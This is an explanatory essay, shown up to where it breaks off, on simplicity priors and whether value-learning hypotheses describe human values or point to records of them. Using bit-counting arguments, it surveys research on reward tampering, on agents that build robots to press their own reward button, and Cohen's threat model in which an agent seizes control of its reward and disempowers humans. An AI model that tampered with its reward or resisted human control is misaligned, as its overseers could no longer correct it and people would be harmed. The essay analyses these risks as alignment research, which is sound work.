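# Simplicity priors and the choice between describing human values and pointing to them

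## What is the difference between describing human values and pointing to them?

Value learning is any method by which an AI system learns what people want, instead of receiving a complete specification from its programmers. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea in 2011. According to LessWrong's *value learning* page, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) and gives each a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in. A much-studied way to set the starting probabilities is to give simpler functions more weight.

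A candidate in the pool can describe human values by spelling out in its own text what people care about. It can also point to them, in which case its text contains only directions to something in the world, such as a person, a record of someone's behaviour or the memory register where a machine stores its rewards, and an instruction to go by whatever is there. Similarly, a cook who wants to please a guest could use a written list of the guest's tastes or the guest's phone number. The phone number is shorter, and it fails in different ways, for instance when somebody else answers.

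### Alice and the donut store

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Alice looking for a place to eat. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but the path runs past a donut store, and when she gets close she turns off and eats there instead.

Evans and colleagues model Alice with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern from psychology in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 and the cafe meal is worth 10 to Alice and the donut 6. At the start, the donut store is 3 steps away and the cafe 5, so the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe meal for 10/6 ≈ 1.67, and she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut counts for its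 full 6, while the cafe meal, still 2 steps away, counts for only 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she goes in for the donut. Her counterpart Beth has similar tastes and the same impatience, but she foresees what would happen at the door, so she takes a longer route and eats at the cafe.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is by a particular person's standards. Alice's and Beth's both rank the cafe above the donut store. A *policy* is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations that never come up, so an observer sees only a small part of it. The *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy. It contains all of an agent's skill, bias and error, so Alice's weakness at the door belongs to her planner, and her liking for the cafe belongs to her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor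 is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy form a *planner-reward pair* for it. One policy can have many such pairs. For example, a woman who loved donuts and wanted a long walk might have taken the same route as Alice.

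*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. LessWrong credits Stuart Russell with posing the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. They still found that many reward functions fit any one policy, so they added rules of thumb to choose among them. A reward function is worth having because it is, in their words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, an assistant that knew Alice wanted the cafe could take her there by another street, while one that had merely copied her steps would take her to the donuts.

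Assuming that an agent plans perfectly can reverse the preference inferred from its behavior. Evans and colleagues gave their program three episodes in which an agent chose a donut store twice and a cafe once. A model that left out impatience inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise. When the model allowed for impatience, the program assigned a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, to a preference for the cafe.

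Inverse reinforcement learning is one form of value learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) lists it among the concrete proposals for an agent that tries to optimise a true utility function it does not know. People can also supply evidence about their values by rating outcomes, comparing them or giving instructions.

### Simplicity counted in bits

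The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and usually written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs the object in a chosen programming language. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than the list of results itself. The K of a hypothesis about reward is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward for each situation.

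A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis h a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, so each extra bit halves the probability. This formal version of Occam's razor goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines Solomonoff's prior for a string as the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, prints something beginning with that string when its input is fair coin flips. The powers of two come from these flips, which produce any particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries and any particular 11-bit program half as often. Many programs may print the same string, but the long ones add little to its probability. According to a standard result restated in *The Algorithmic Regulator*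 (2025), the total probability of all programs for a finite string is at most a constant times that of the shortest one, and the share from programs at least k bits longer than the shortest shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k).

When a learner compares two hypotheses, only the difference in length matters. Let A be the shorter one and B the longer. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A against B = 2^(K(B) − K(A)) × P(data given A) / P(data given B).

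If A is 20 bits shorter, it starts out 2^20 (about a million) times more likely. Twenty bits is less than three letters of text in the usual computer encoding.

Evidence can reverse A's lead. If B gave an observation twice the probability that A did, the odds in favor of A halve. Twenty such observations bring A and B level, and thirty put B ahead by about a thousand to one. A single observation to which A gave probability zero rules A out. But if A and B predict all the data equally well, the fraction at the end of the formula always equals 1. The odds then stay at a million to one, and the learner keeps its initial preference for A however much data it sees.

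A *speed prior* also penalises the computing time a hypothesis needs. In the version that Filan and colleagues propose, a program of length |p| that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−|p|)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

### The choice of language

K depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages U and V, an object's K in U and its K in V differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every object. An interpreter for V written in U, followed by the shortest program for the object in V, is a program in U that outputs the same object. So K in U is at most K in V plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with the languages swapped. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found this invariance theorem independently in the 1960s. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008)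 also explains the constant as the length of an interpreter, using a LISP program that interprets the other language.

The constant matters less as the data grow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for any two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol of a growing sequence converges to the same value on both. But Sterkenburg also warns that "up to a constant" can mean a gap of any size when the sequence is fixed and the machines vary. The invariance theorem permits even Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme case, a language whose designer has reserved the one-symbol program "0" for the intended account of a person's planner and reward function and left only enormously long programs for every rival account.

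Milder cases cause trouble too. On what *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) calls a "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the second string is simpler, so after a run of zeros the two machines give different predictions for the next symbol. Defenders of the approach reply that such differences disappear as data accumulate. That is a good reply when data can distinguish the hypotheses, but if two hypotheses about reward predict all the same data, more data can't change the relative odds set by the choice of language.

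The reply also does not extend from predicting to acting. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when a predictor faces a computable sequence, changing the machine alters the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions, has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences.

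A lead of 20 bits therefore means little until someone has chosen the language, because an interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another takes thousands of bits or more. Switching languages won't reverse a lead much larger than the length of the interpreters.

### Writing values out, or saying where they are

A *description hypothesis* is a hypothesis about reward that writes out what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a set of pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the worth the person would give it on encountering it, including outcomes the person has never thought about. A description hypothesis has to reproduce all of these pairs. It can describe regular patterns briefly, as a short program can print a million zeros, but it has to include every irregularity in what Alice would care about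 if it came up, such as how much she likes the cafe, how much more she likes it with a friend, and what she would give up to keep a promise.

A *pointer hypothesis* is a hypothesis about reward that identifies a record in the world and derives the reward from it. Its *locator* finds the record, which might be Alice's brain, the history of her choices or a reward register in a computer. Its *extractor* turns the record into a reward function. This takes very little processing if the record is a register that holds a number, but a history of walks past donut stores requires all of inverse reinforcement learning, including the planner.

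Pointing is attractive because a pointer can be short even when the values it refers to are very detailed. In Demski's *The Pointers Problem*, the "compressed pointer problem" is how to give a system a small amount of information that points at human values, so that it learns them properly. A system could have the abstract goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, and its value function might then be much simpler than theirs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) draws a similar distinction within trained models that pursue their own objectives. Training can put the designers' full objective into the model's own objective. Or the model can learn about the designers' objective as part of learning about the world, and training can change the model's own objective to "point to" that knowledge. This kind of pointer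 works only if the model already has that knowledge.

### When the record changes

A learner reads a *fixed pointer* once and keeps the result, but reads a *live pointer* again whenever the world changes. "What Alice wanted on 1 January" is a fixed pointer, and "what Alice wants", meaning at the moment, is a live one. If she stops liking the cafe in spring, a learner with the live pointer stops booking the table, while a learner with the fixed pointer keeps booking it. However, a live pointer can give a system a reason to change what people want. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. A system that aims to satisfy whatever people currently want has a reason to give it to them.

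*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalises the distinction. In its example, an agent on a grid pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and two tiles on the grid hold the reward for each diamond and each rock. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent can flip the sign of either number by stepping on its tile. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the reward it will actually receive, which at every future step depends on what the tiles hold at that step. The tiles therefore work as a live pointer, and the agent's best plan is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect both diamonds and rocks.

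Suppose the tiles have held the intended numbers for a thousand rounds and nobody has touched them. The goal area contains two diamonds and three rocks, and a learner is comparing three hypotheses about what reward is.

| Hypothesis about reward | Tiles untouched | Both tiles set to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description: +1 per diamond, −1 per rock | 2 − 3 = −1 | −1 |
| Fixed pointer: the numbers on the tiles in round 1 | −1 | −1 |
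| Live pointer: the numbers on the tiles now | −1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

For a thousand rounds, the three hypotheses give the same number whatever is in the goal area, so the data don't change the odds the prior set among them. Once somebody steps on a tile, hauling rocks becomes the recommended action under the live pointer, while rocks still count as a loss under the description.

A fixed pointer carries its own risk, because the record may be wrong when the agent reads it. In the original example, the tiles initially reward rocks, and visiting the user's tile corrects them. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that scores its whole plan by the numbers on the tiles at the time of planning. If this agent also foresees that new numbers would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A variant that ignores this effect when planning neither avoids the user nor tampers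 with the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Both agents reread the tiles at each step, so neither uses a fixed pointer in the strict sense, but each plan relies on a single reading.

Descriptions and pointers also stop fitting the data equally well once a label is wrong. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a system that has to learn what it means for a strawberry to be on a pedestal. One person puts objects there, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. "There is a strawberry", "this person thinks there is a strawberry" and "something pressed the button" can all fit the training labels. If the person at the button slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, only the hypothesis about the button accounts for the label, so it becomes more likely. The same thing happens if the system later experiments by building a small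 robot to press the button. More data of this kind would strengthen the wrong hypothesis, because the labels come from the button.

This raises two problems. The first is estimating the lengths of the description and the pointer in bits to find which is shorter. When a learner's data fit both, even a modest difference in length decides between them. The second is getting from behaviour to values. A learner that starts from what Alice does needs some account of her planner, whether it writes her values out or extracts them from the record of her walks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity cannot supply that account by itself.

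## How many bits does each kind of hypothesis cost?

A pointer hypothesis needs a world-model as well as its locator and extractor, because the locator searches the world-model for the record. The world-model is the program the learner uses to represent the world. It might consist of the laws of physics and a starting state, or of learned facts about streets, shops and people. The combined length of the world-model, locator and extractor is an upper limit on the complexity of the resulting reward function.

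### An upper bound from the parts

Let w be the shortest program that outputs the world-model, l the shortest program that takes a world-model and returns the record, and e the shortest program that takes a record and returns a reward function. A few fixed lines of code can run w, hand its output to l, hand the record to e and print the result. Together these pieces form a program for the reward function R. K(R) therefore can't exceed the length of this program:

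K(R) ≤ K(world-model) + K(locator) + K(extractor) + c.

The small term c covers the fixed lines and the information the machine needs to separate one part from the next. If each program marks its own end, c is a constant for the chosen language. Otherwise the code must include each part's length, which takes about 30 bits for a part of a billion bits.

A description hypothesis has to mean a program that computes R without using the record. For Alice, that is a program that works out the reward from the cafe, the donuts and the company, without using information about her brain or her past choices. If the definition allowed programs that use the record, a pointer would also count as a description, and by the bound, the shortest description could never be more than c bits longer than the shortest pointer. Under the narrower definition, K(R) is roughly the length of the shortest description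 or the shortest pointer, whichever is smaller.

By the same bound, no pointer to R can be more than c bits shorter than K(R). If the shortest program for R has a million bits, the world-model, the locator and the extractor must together supply about a million bits.

All this applies to a fixed pointer. A live pointer takes the current state of the world as input, so its program needs only the locator, the extractor and some connecting code.

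### What remains once the learner has a world-model

A learner that predicts what it will see next needs a world-model under any hypothesis about reward. The description and the pointer can both use this world-model, so the bits that specify it cancel from the odds between them. The odds therefore depend on the conditional description length K(R | world-model), which is the length of the shortest program for R when the world-model is given. The pointer then needs only enough bits to specify its locator and extractor.

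The pointer can become shorter than the description if the learner already has a world-model that the pointer can use. Suppose the world-model takes 1,000,000 bits, the locator 300, the extractor 50,000 and the description 200,000. For a learner starting from nothing, the pointer takes 1,050,300 bits, far more than the description. For a learner that already has the world-model, the pointer takes only 50,300 additional bits, almost 150,000 fewer than the description, unless the description can also save bits by using the world-model.

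A description can usually reuse concepts from the learner's world-model. One that gives 10 points for a meal at the vegetarian cafe needs a way to recognise cafes and meals, and a learner with a good world-model already has one. A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* similarly argues that human values take far fewer bits to specify given a snapshot of the internet than they would from nothing. Whether the shorter program is a description or a pointer depends on how it uses the snapshot. It is a description if it borrows the concept of a cafe and attaches a worth to it, and a pointer if it looks up what Alice wrote about cafes.

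So once the world-model is given, the pointer is shorter than the description if its locator and extractor together take fewer bits. The extractor may be large if it has to include a planner. The locator's size is easier to estimate.

### The length of an address

Picking one item out of N takes about log₂ N bits if no item is easier to specify than the others. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking one of those cubic metres takes 268 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking one of those seconds takes another 59. The total is 327 bits, about what a computer uses to store 41 characters of plain text.

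| What the locator specifies | Number of possibilities | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| One cubic metre in the observable universe | 3.6 × 10^80 | 268 bits |
| One second in its history | 4.4 × 10^17 | 59 bits |
| One cubic millimetre within the cubic metre | 10^9 | 30 bits more |
| Any second of an 80-year life, if all serve equally well | 2.5 × 10^9 | 31 bits fewer |
| Any of 8 billion people, if all serve equally well | 8 × 10^9 | 33 bits fewer |

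The address is shorter in the last two rows because a locator can be less specific when many targets are acceptable. With n acceptable targets, the address is about log₂ n bits shorter.

This is a rough estimate. The program also has to fix an origin, axes and units for its coordinates, and the cubic metre around Alice may contain other objects. But landmarks can shorten the address. In a learned world-model that already has an entry for every living person, an entry number takes 33 bits. If Alice is the only person in the model, "the person" is enough to identify her.

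### A brain as a universe plus an address

Writing out the state of every cell in a brain would take an enormous number of bits. Because addresses can be short, a program could instead specify the brain by stating the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, running them forward and giving the brain's address. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that this is the shortest description of a brain. Although the universe is far bigger than a brain, a shorter program may be able to output it. Similarly, a one-line formula generates the endlessly detailed Mandelbrot set, and the formula plus the coordinates of a small window can take far fewer bits than a list of the pixels in that window.

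Christiano wanted to assign probabilities to experiences, giving more weight to those with short specifications. A commenter on the essay replied that there are many other ways to compress a brain, such as applying a good compression algorithm directly to its state, and asked whether all of relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of Socrates, or of a cow. Specifying an object by describing the universe that contains it takes a fixed number of bits for the laws and the initial state, so this method gives a shorter description only if the object has enough detail of its own. The commenter admitted that neither side had offered much justification, and neither estimated how much detail is enough.

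Others raised the choice of language, which could make almost any laws of physics look simple, and the question of where the brain ends. One reader saw no principled line between a memory that takes a long time to recall and a note in a notebook on the desk. The same question arises for a locator of Alice's values if she keeps her resolutions in a diary.

A program might also save bits by using the same code for both the world and the address, so adding up the parts gives only an upper limit. Christiano has since said he does not straightforwardly endorse the picture of a program that first builds a world and then picks an observer out of it.

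Even if the argument is right, its result may be of little use. Christiano (2011) observes in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. Someone who hoped to isolate what is distinctive about the person would get a theory of physics instead.

The computation involved is also enormous. K doesn't count it, but the speed prior of Filan and colleagues adds log₂ t bits for a run of t steps. A run of 10^120 steps would therefore add only about 399 bits, not much more than the address. But if simulating n quantum particles on an ordinary computer takes around 2^n steps, the penalty is about n bits, or about 5 × 10^22 bits for the atoms in a single gram of carbon. In that case, almost any direct description of a brain would take fewer bits.

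### When physics is random

The 327-bit address assumes that the world-model produces one definite history. But in quantum mechanics, the program that describes observed reality is probabilistic, as Scott Aaronson notes in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*. He considers it no less lawlike, because the theory still gives a perfect algorithm for the probabilities. A short program for such laws yields a huge range of possible histories, most of which don't contain Alice, so the locator has to specify the history as well as the place and time.

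Specifying an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The locator doesn't need to specify chance events that don't affect the record. If the histories with the right record at the right address have total probability f, the locator needs log₂(1/f) extra bits. But f is tiny if chance helped determine which mutations spread among Alice's ancestors, which sperm fertilized which egg when she was conceived, and what happened to her as a child.

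One of Christiano's readers compared this to the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible book of a certain length. If each book has a million characters from an alphabet of 32, there are 32^1,000,000 books, so specifying one book's location takes 5 million bits, as many as writing out its text. Similarly, if chance put a million incompressible bits into Alice's values, the bound implies that every program that outputs those values from the bare laws is at least about a million bits long, whether it is a description or a pointer.

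In another exchange under *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, a reader asked whether a preference for simple experiences means that someone who tosses a coin ten times should expect ten heads more often than once in 1,024. Christiano said no, because the shortest description of experiencing any outcome is still the universe plus an address, with an added statement of how the coins fell. "All heads" may be slightly shorter to state than an irregular sequence, but he noted that ordinary Solomonoff induction slightly favors it too.

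A pointer takes few bits again when the learner has already observed the relevant history. A learner that has met Alice, or read about her, has evidence about which history it is in, and it stores what it has learned in its world-model to predict what comes next. Both kinds of hypothesis can use that information without spending extra bits on it, so the locator needs only an address in the known world. A live pointer needs even less stored information, because the learner can consult the record when a question comes up.

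### The claim that human values are complex

A short pointer has an advantage only if the description is long. The best-known argument that the description must be long is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*. He claims that no short specification of an AI's goals would lead it to do acceptably right things unless it could keep learning from humans. He restricts this claim to "non-meta" goals, so it covers descriptions of values but not an instruction to find out what people want and do that.

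Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He thinks most attempts to reduce one value to another fail once someone looks for a more effective means to the supposed end. For example, a little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but a powerful system that cared only about happiness would have better options, such as making vast numbers of brains and setting them to maximum pleasure.

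He divides the thesis into three claims. Intrinsic complexity means that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Incompressibility means that clever attempts to shorten their description will fail. Fragility means that small errors in the specification destroy most of the value. For example, a system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of it if the missing 50 bytes included the requirement that somebody be conscious.

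He expects human values to be incompressible mainly because of a counting argument. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can be shortened by even 10 bytes. This argument isn't decisive, because evolution and culture didn't draw human values at random from all possible strings, and many products of regular processes compress well. The long record of failed attempts to reduce human values to something simpler is better evidence, though it can't rule out a reduction that nobody has tried.

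Yudkowsky describes a possible exception. A machine with perhaps 100 states might specify human values by rerunning whole evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. He sets it aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would harm the minds inside it. This specification is a universe plus a pointer, so his thesis is compatible with a very small K(R).

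Yudkowsky has illustrated the fragility claim by comparing a nearly correct specification to a phone number with 90% of its digits right, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the intended person. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* responds that knowledge about how to treat people is different, because some of it is essential but most of it concerns details. Parents, for example, make many mistakes and still raise healthy children. But a doctor who knows 99.99% of a textbook and believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, so the overall percentage of correct knowledge reveals little about the harm. The phone number comparison fits pointers better, because a single wrong bit in a locator can make it point to another galaxy.

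Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, accepts that values are complex but denies that they must lead to a complex future. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but experience pleasure. The alien cares about this desire far more than anything else but can't act on it, so he behaves like a human. If he passed his values on to a superintelligent AI, it would create a very simple universe, even though his values are more complex than a human's.

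The lengths of a reward function and of the outcome it favours are related in one direction only. For a finite set of options, a program can list them, score each one with R and print the winner, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of options) + K(R) + c.

A simple R and a simple set of options therefore guarantee a simple best outcome, but we can't infer the length of R from a simple outcome. Dai suggests that only a few human values may still benefit from more resources once a whole galaxy's are available. A system with only those values might then achieve most of what people want, and its description would be much shorter. This works only if values contribute to the total by addition. If freedom multiplies the worth of pleasure, for example, leaving out freedom could make the rest worthless. The shortcut also applies only to choices on that scale, so it wouldn't help a system decide where to take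 Alice for lunch.

The length of R also depends on which of a person's tendencies count as values. Some people might decide on reflection that boredom is only a habit they would happily lose. Someone who discards many tendencies this way could end up with simple values. But even a simple-sounding goal such as maximising pleasure leaves a lot to specify, including which physical processes count as pleasure and how to compare infinite populations.

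### What the genome can hold

The human genome limits how many bits are needed to describe the inborn part of human values. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because there are four possibilities, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Describing the inborn part of values can't take many more bits than describing the genome and the rules by which a body grows from it.

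*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* makes this argument for a machine with unlimited computing power. Given the genomes of humans and their crops, some biochemistry and basic facts about the Earth, the machine could simulate whole societies and learn from them what people value. Much of the genome probably has little effect, so the essay suggests that the ceiling may be 10 to 100 times too high, which would lower it to between 60 million and 600 million bits.

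The objection is that people learn many of their values. A brain with a fairly simple inborn reward system can acquire complicated values from complicated experience, just as a neural network with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from its data. The essay accepts that its ceiling leaves out history and social context. A ceiling for everything Alice values has to include the relevant parts of her experience:

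K(Alice's values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(rules of development) + c.

Her liking for one particular cafe isn't in her genes. For values that nearly all humans share, the experience term should be smaller, because it only has to cover what their lives have in common.

The essay also estimates how much information an AI only slightly more capable than people would need in a form it could use. The low estimate, based on zookeeping, is about 10^8 bytes, the size of ten 1,000-page books on looking after animals and ten on veterinary medicine. According to the essay, these would be enough to teach a capable reader to care for one species. The high estimate is a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, or about 10^11 bytes (perhaps 10^12 with illustrations). The range is therefore about 800 million to 8 trillion bits. The low estimate is optimistic, since a zoo can keep an animal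 alive without giving it most of what it wants.

These numbers are all upper bounds, and a real description could be much shorter. Finding a short program for an object shows that the object is simple, but proving that no short program exists is harder. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a number L such that we can't use those axioms to prove that any particular object's K is greater than L. The claim that human values need hundreds of millions of bits therefore can't be proved in the usual way.

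### Are values low-dimensional?

In a recent dispute, some researchers have argued that human values have only a few dimensions. They picture a reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as safety, fairness and comfort:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where s is a situation, each φ measures one feature of it, each w says how much that feature matters, and k is the number of dimensions. In their view, the inconsistency of human values is a sign that the brain squeezes many considerations through a narrow channel, and this should make the values easier to learn.

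They support this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations that lets a learner perform nearly as well as an expert:

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions and 120 million for ten. Advocates of low-dimensional values conclude that learning would be hopeless with 1,000 dimensions and may be possible with ten. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a learner might manage with far fewer. It also assumes that the learner already knows how to measure every feature.

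Because of that assumption, having few dimensions doesn't imply a short description. Ten weights of 16 bits each take 160 bits, but the program also has to compute the features, and "fairness" might take millions of bits to define. Even a reward function with one dimension can have an enormous K if its single feature is "how good this is".

The other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a language model that has learned to write bad code also starts to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this general badness. Some infer that the model's understanding of morality takes up very little space. Critics reply that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is meaningful only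 to a system that already has the concept.

One defender of the low-dimensional view conceded this and offered a weaker argument. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, is 64 billion bits long, and it contains a decent approximation of human ideas of goodness along with everything else it encodes. This sets an upper limit on the length of that approximation, but the limit is about ten times the size of the genome.

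*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* gives a different reason to expect a limit. It argues that people care only about things they could fairly easily understand or influence, or about things that resemble these. Someone may care about a diamond, for example, but is unlikely to care about the quantum entanglement of its atoms. If this is right, no feature in a human reward function can be arbitrarily complicated. But there could still be a great many features, and even finding a song beautiful may depend on brain processes that take a lot of bits to reproduce.

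Advocates of low-dimensional values have also proposed a test that asks people to choose between pairs of options and measures how well their earlier answers predict the next one. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 questions. That result would show that a few numbers capture most of the differences in how people answer. It would not show how long a program must be to work out how much of each feature is present in a situation the questions didn't cover.

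## What does the shortest pointer actually point at?

Suppose an assistant books Alice's meals and learns from her ratings. She eats, forms an opinion and taps thumbs up or thumbs down on her phone. The phone sends the tap to a server, where a program writes a 1 or a 0 into the memory cell from which the assistant reads its reward. While everything works, a meal that suits her leads to a 1 in the cell. A pointer hypothesis could take the reward from any step in this process, and all of them would fit the data equally well.

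| Where the pointer leads | What could separate it from the row above |
|---|---|
| Whether the meal was what Alice wanted | |
| What she thinks of the meal | The vegetarian soup contains fish stock, and she doesn't know |
| The rating she gives | The cook is a friend and is watching her |
| The log of taps on the server | Her nephew has the phone |
| The memory cell | Somebody edits the cell |

Given the world-model, these pointers differ in length only because of their locators and extractors. A learner must identify its own reward input before it can learn from it, so a pointer to the memory cell may add almost no length. A pointer to what Alice wanted must include instructions for finding her and interpreting her brain or behaviour. The pointers nearest the learner's input are therefore often the shortest, and a simplicity prior gives them a higher initial probability.

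### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne ask what a very capable agent would do about this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their idealised agent learns its goal from its observations, and they find that it can never separate a message about the world from the thing the message refers to. People may send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, but the agent can always suppose that sending the reward pleased them.

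Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes the problem of measuring what people care about. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

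Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. One is that reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model because the box is far from the agent's own computation. The other is that reward equals the number the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. An agent that maximises the number on the box improves the world, because the box is always right, but one that maximises the number the camera sees could do equally well by showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it.

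The argument then needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the cost of a test against the value of the answer.
3. It has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis in favour of the box hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is cheap.
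5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control over its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people who want to stop it.

Cohen bases the first assumption on what general competence requires. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns points. The second assumption allows an agent to skip some tests. If it thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other (a lead of about 30 bits) and cared only about its next five rewards, testing would waste time.

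The third assumption is about description length, and it can fail. For a program that only plays chess, "reward comes from winning" requires modeling a chessboard, while "reward comes from a computer on Earth that judges the game won" requires modeling much more. Cohen expects such a program to treat winning as its goal without considering the computer. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds few bits.

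Under the first three assumptions, the agent takes both hypotheses seriously, and under the fourth it tests them. For example, while the box shows 0.6, the agent could put a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The resulting reward of 1 would refute the box hypothesis.

The last two assumptions lead from there to disaster. An agent that only taped the paper in place would soon lose its reward, because people would notice and switch it off. So the best plan for long-run reward is to gain enough power that nobody can interfere, and then to keep adding protection. If a defence against comets would cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent builds it, since its goal doesn't penalise using energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for resources, in which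 the agent leaves people no energy for growing food. Cohen doubts that other AI systems could stop the agent, because it could offer to secure their rewards along with its own.

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the reward signal with recordings of human behaviour, but Cohen thinks it has much the same problem. The agent is meant to infer that Alice walked to the cafe because she wanted to eat there. But every recorded action also enters the machine's memory, so the agent could infer instead that she walked there to put a human-like action into that memory. It would then take over the machine to make sure that human-like actions kept arriving. Cohen adds that an agent is somewhat more likely to find this proximal model implausible from the start than it would be with a reward signal. One possible reason is that people went to cafes long before anyone recorded them, which a learner with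 a good world-model would know.

### Five tests and a label that passes them all

A learner with a simplicity prior can still reach the right hypothesis, even if it starts out favoring a wrong one. If "the meal was what Alice wanted" is 30 bits longer than "the log on the server shows thumbs up", the log hypothesis starts with odds of 2^30, or about a billion to one, in its favor.

Now suppose the engineers look for meals where the log and the truth come apart, such as the evening when her nephew had the phone. They interview Alice about each of these meals and store a final label, which matches the truth 99% of the time. Both hypotheses allow for a 1% error rate. If the final label matches the truth, the intended hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.99 and the log hypothesis gave it 0.01. Each such test therefore favours the intended hypothesis by a factor of 99, or

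log₂(0.99 / 0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits.

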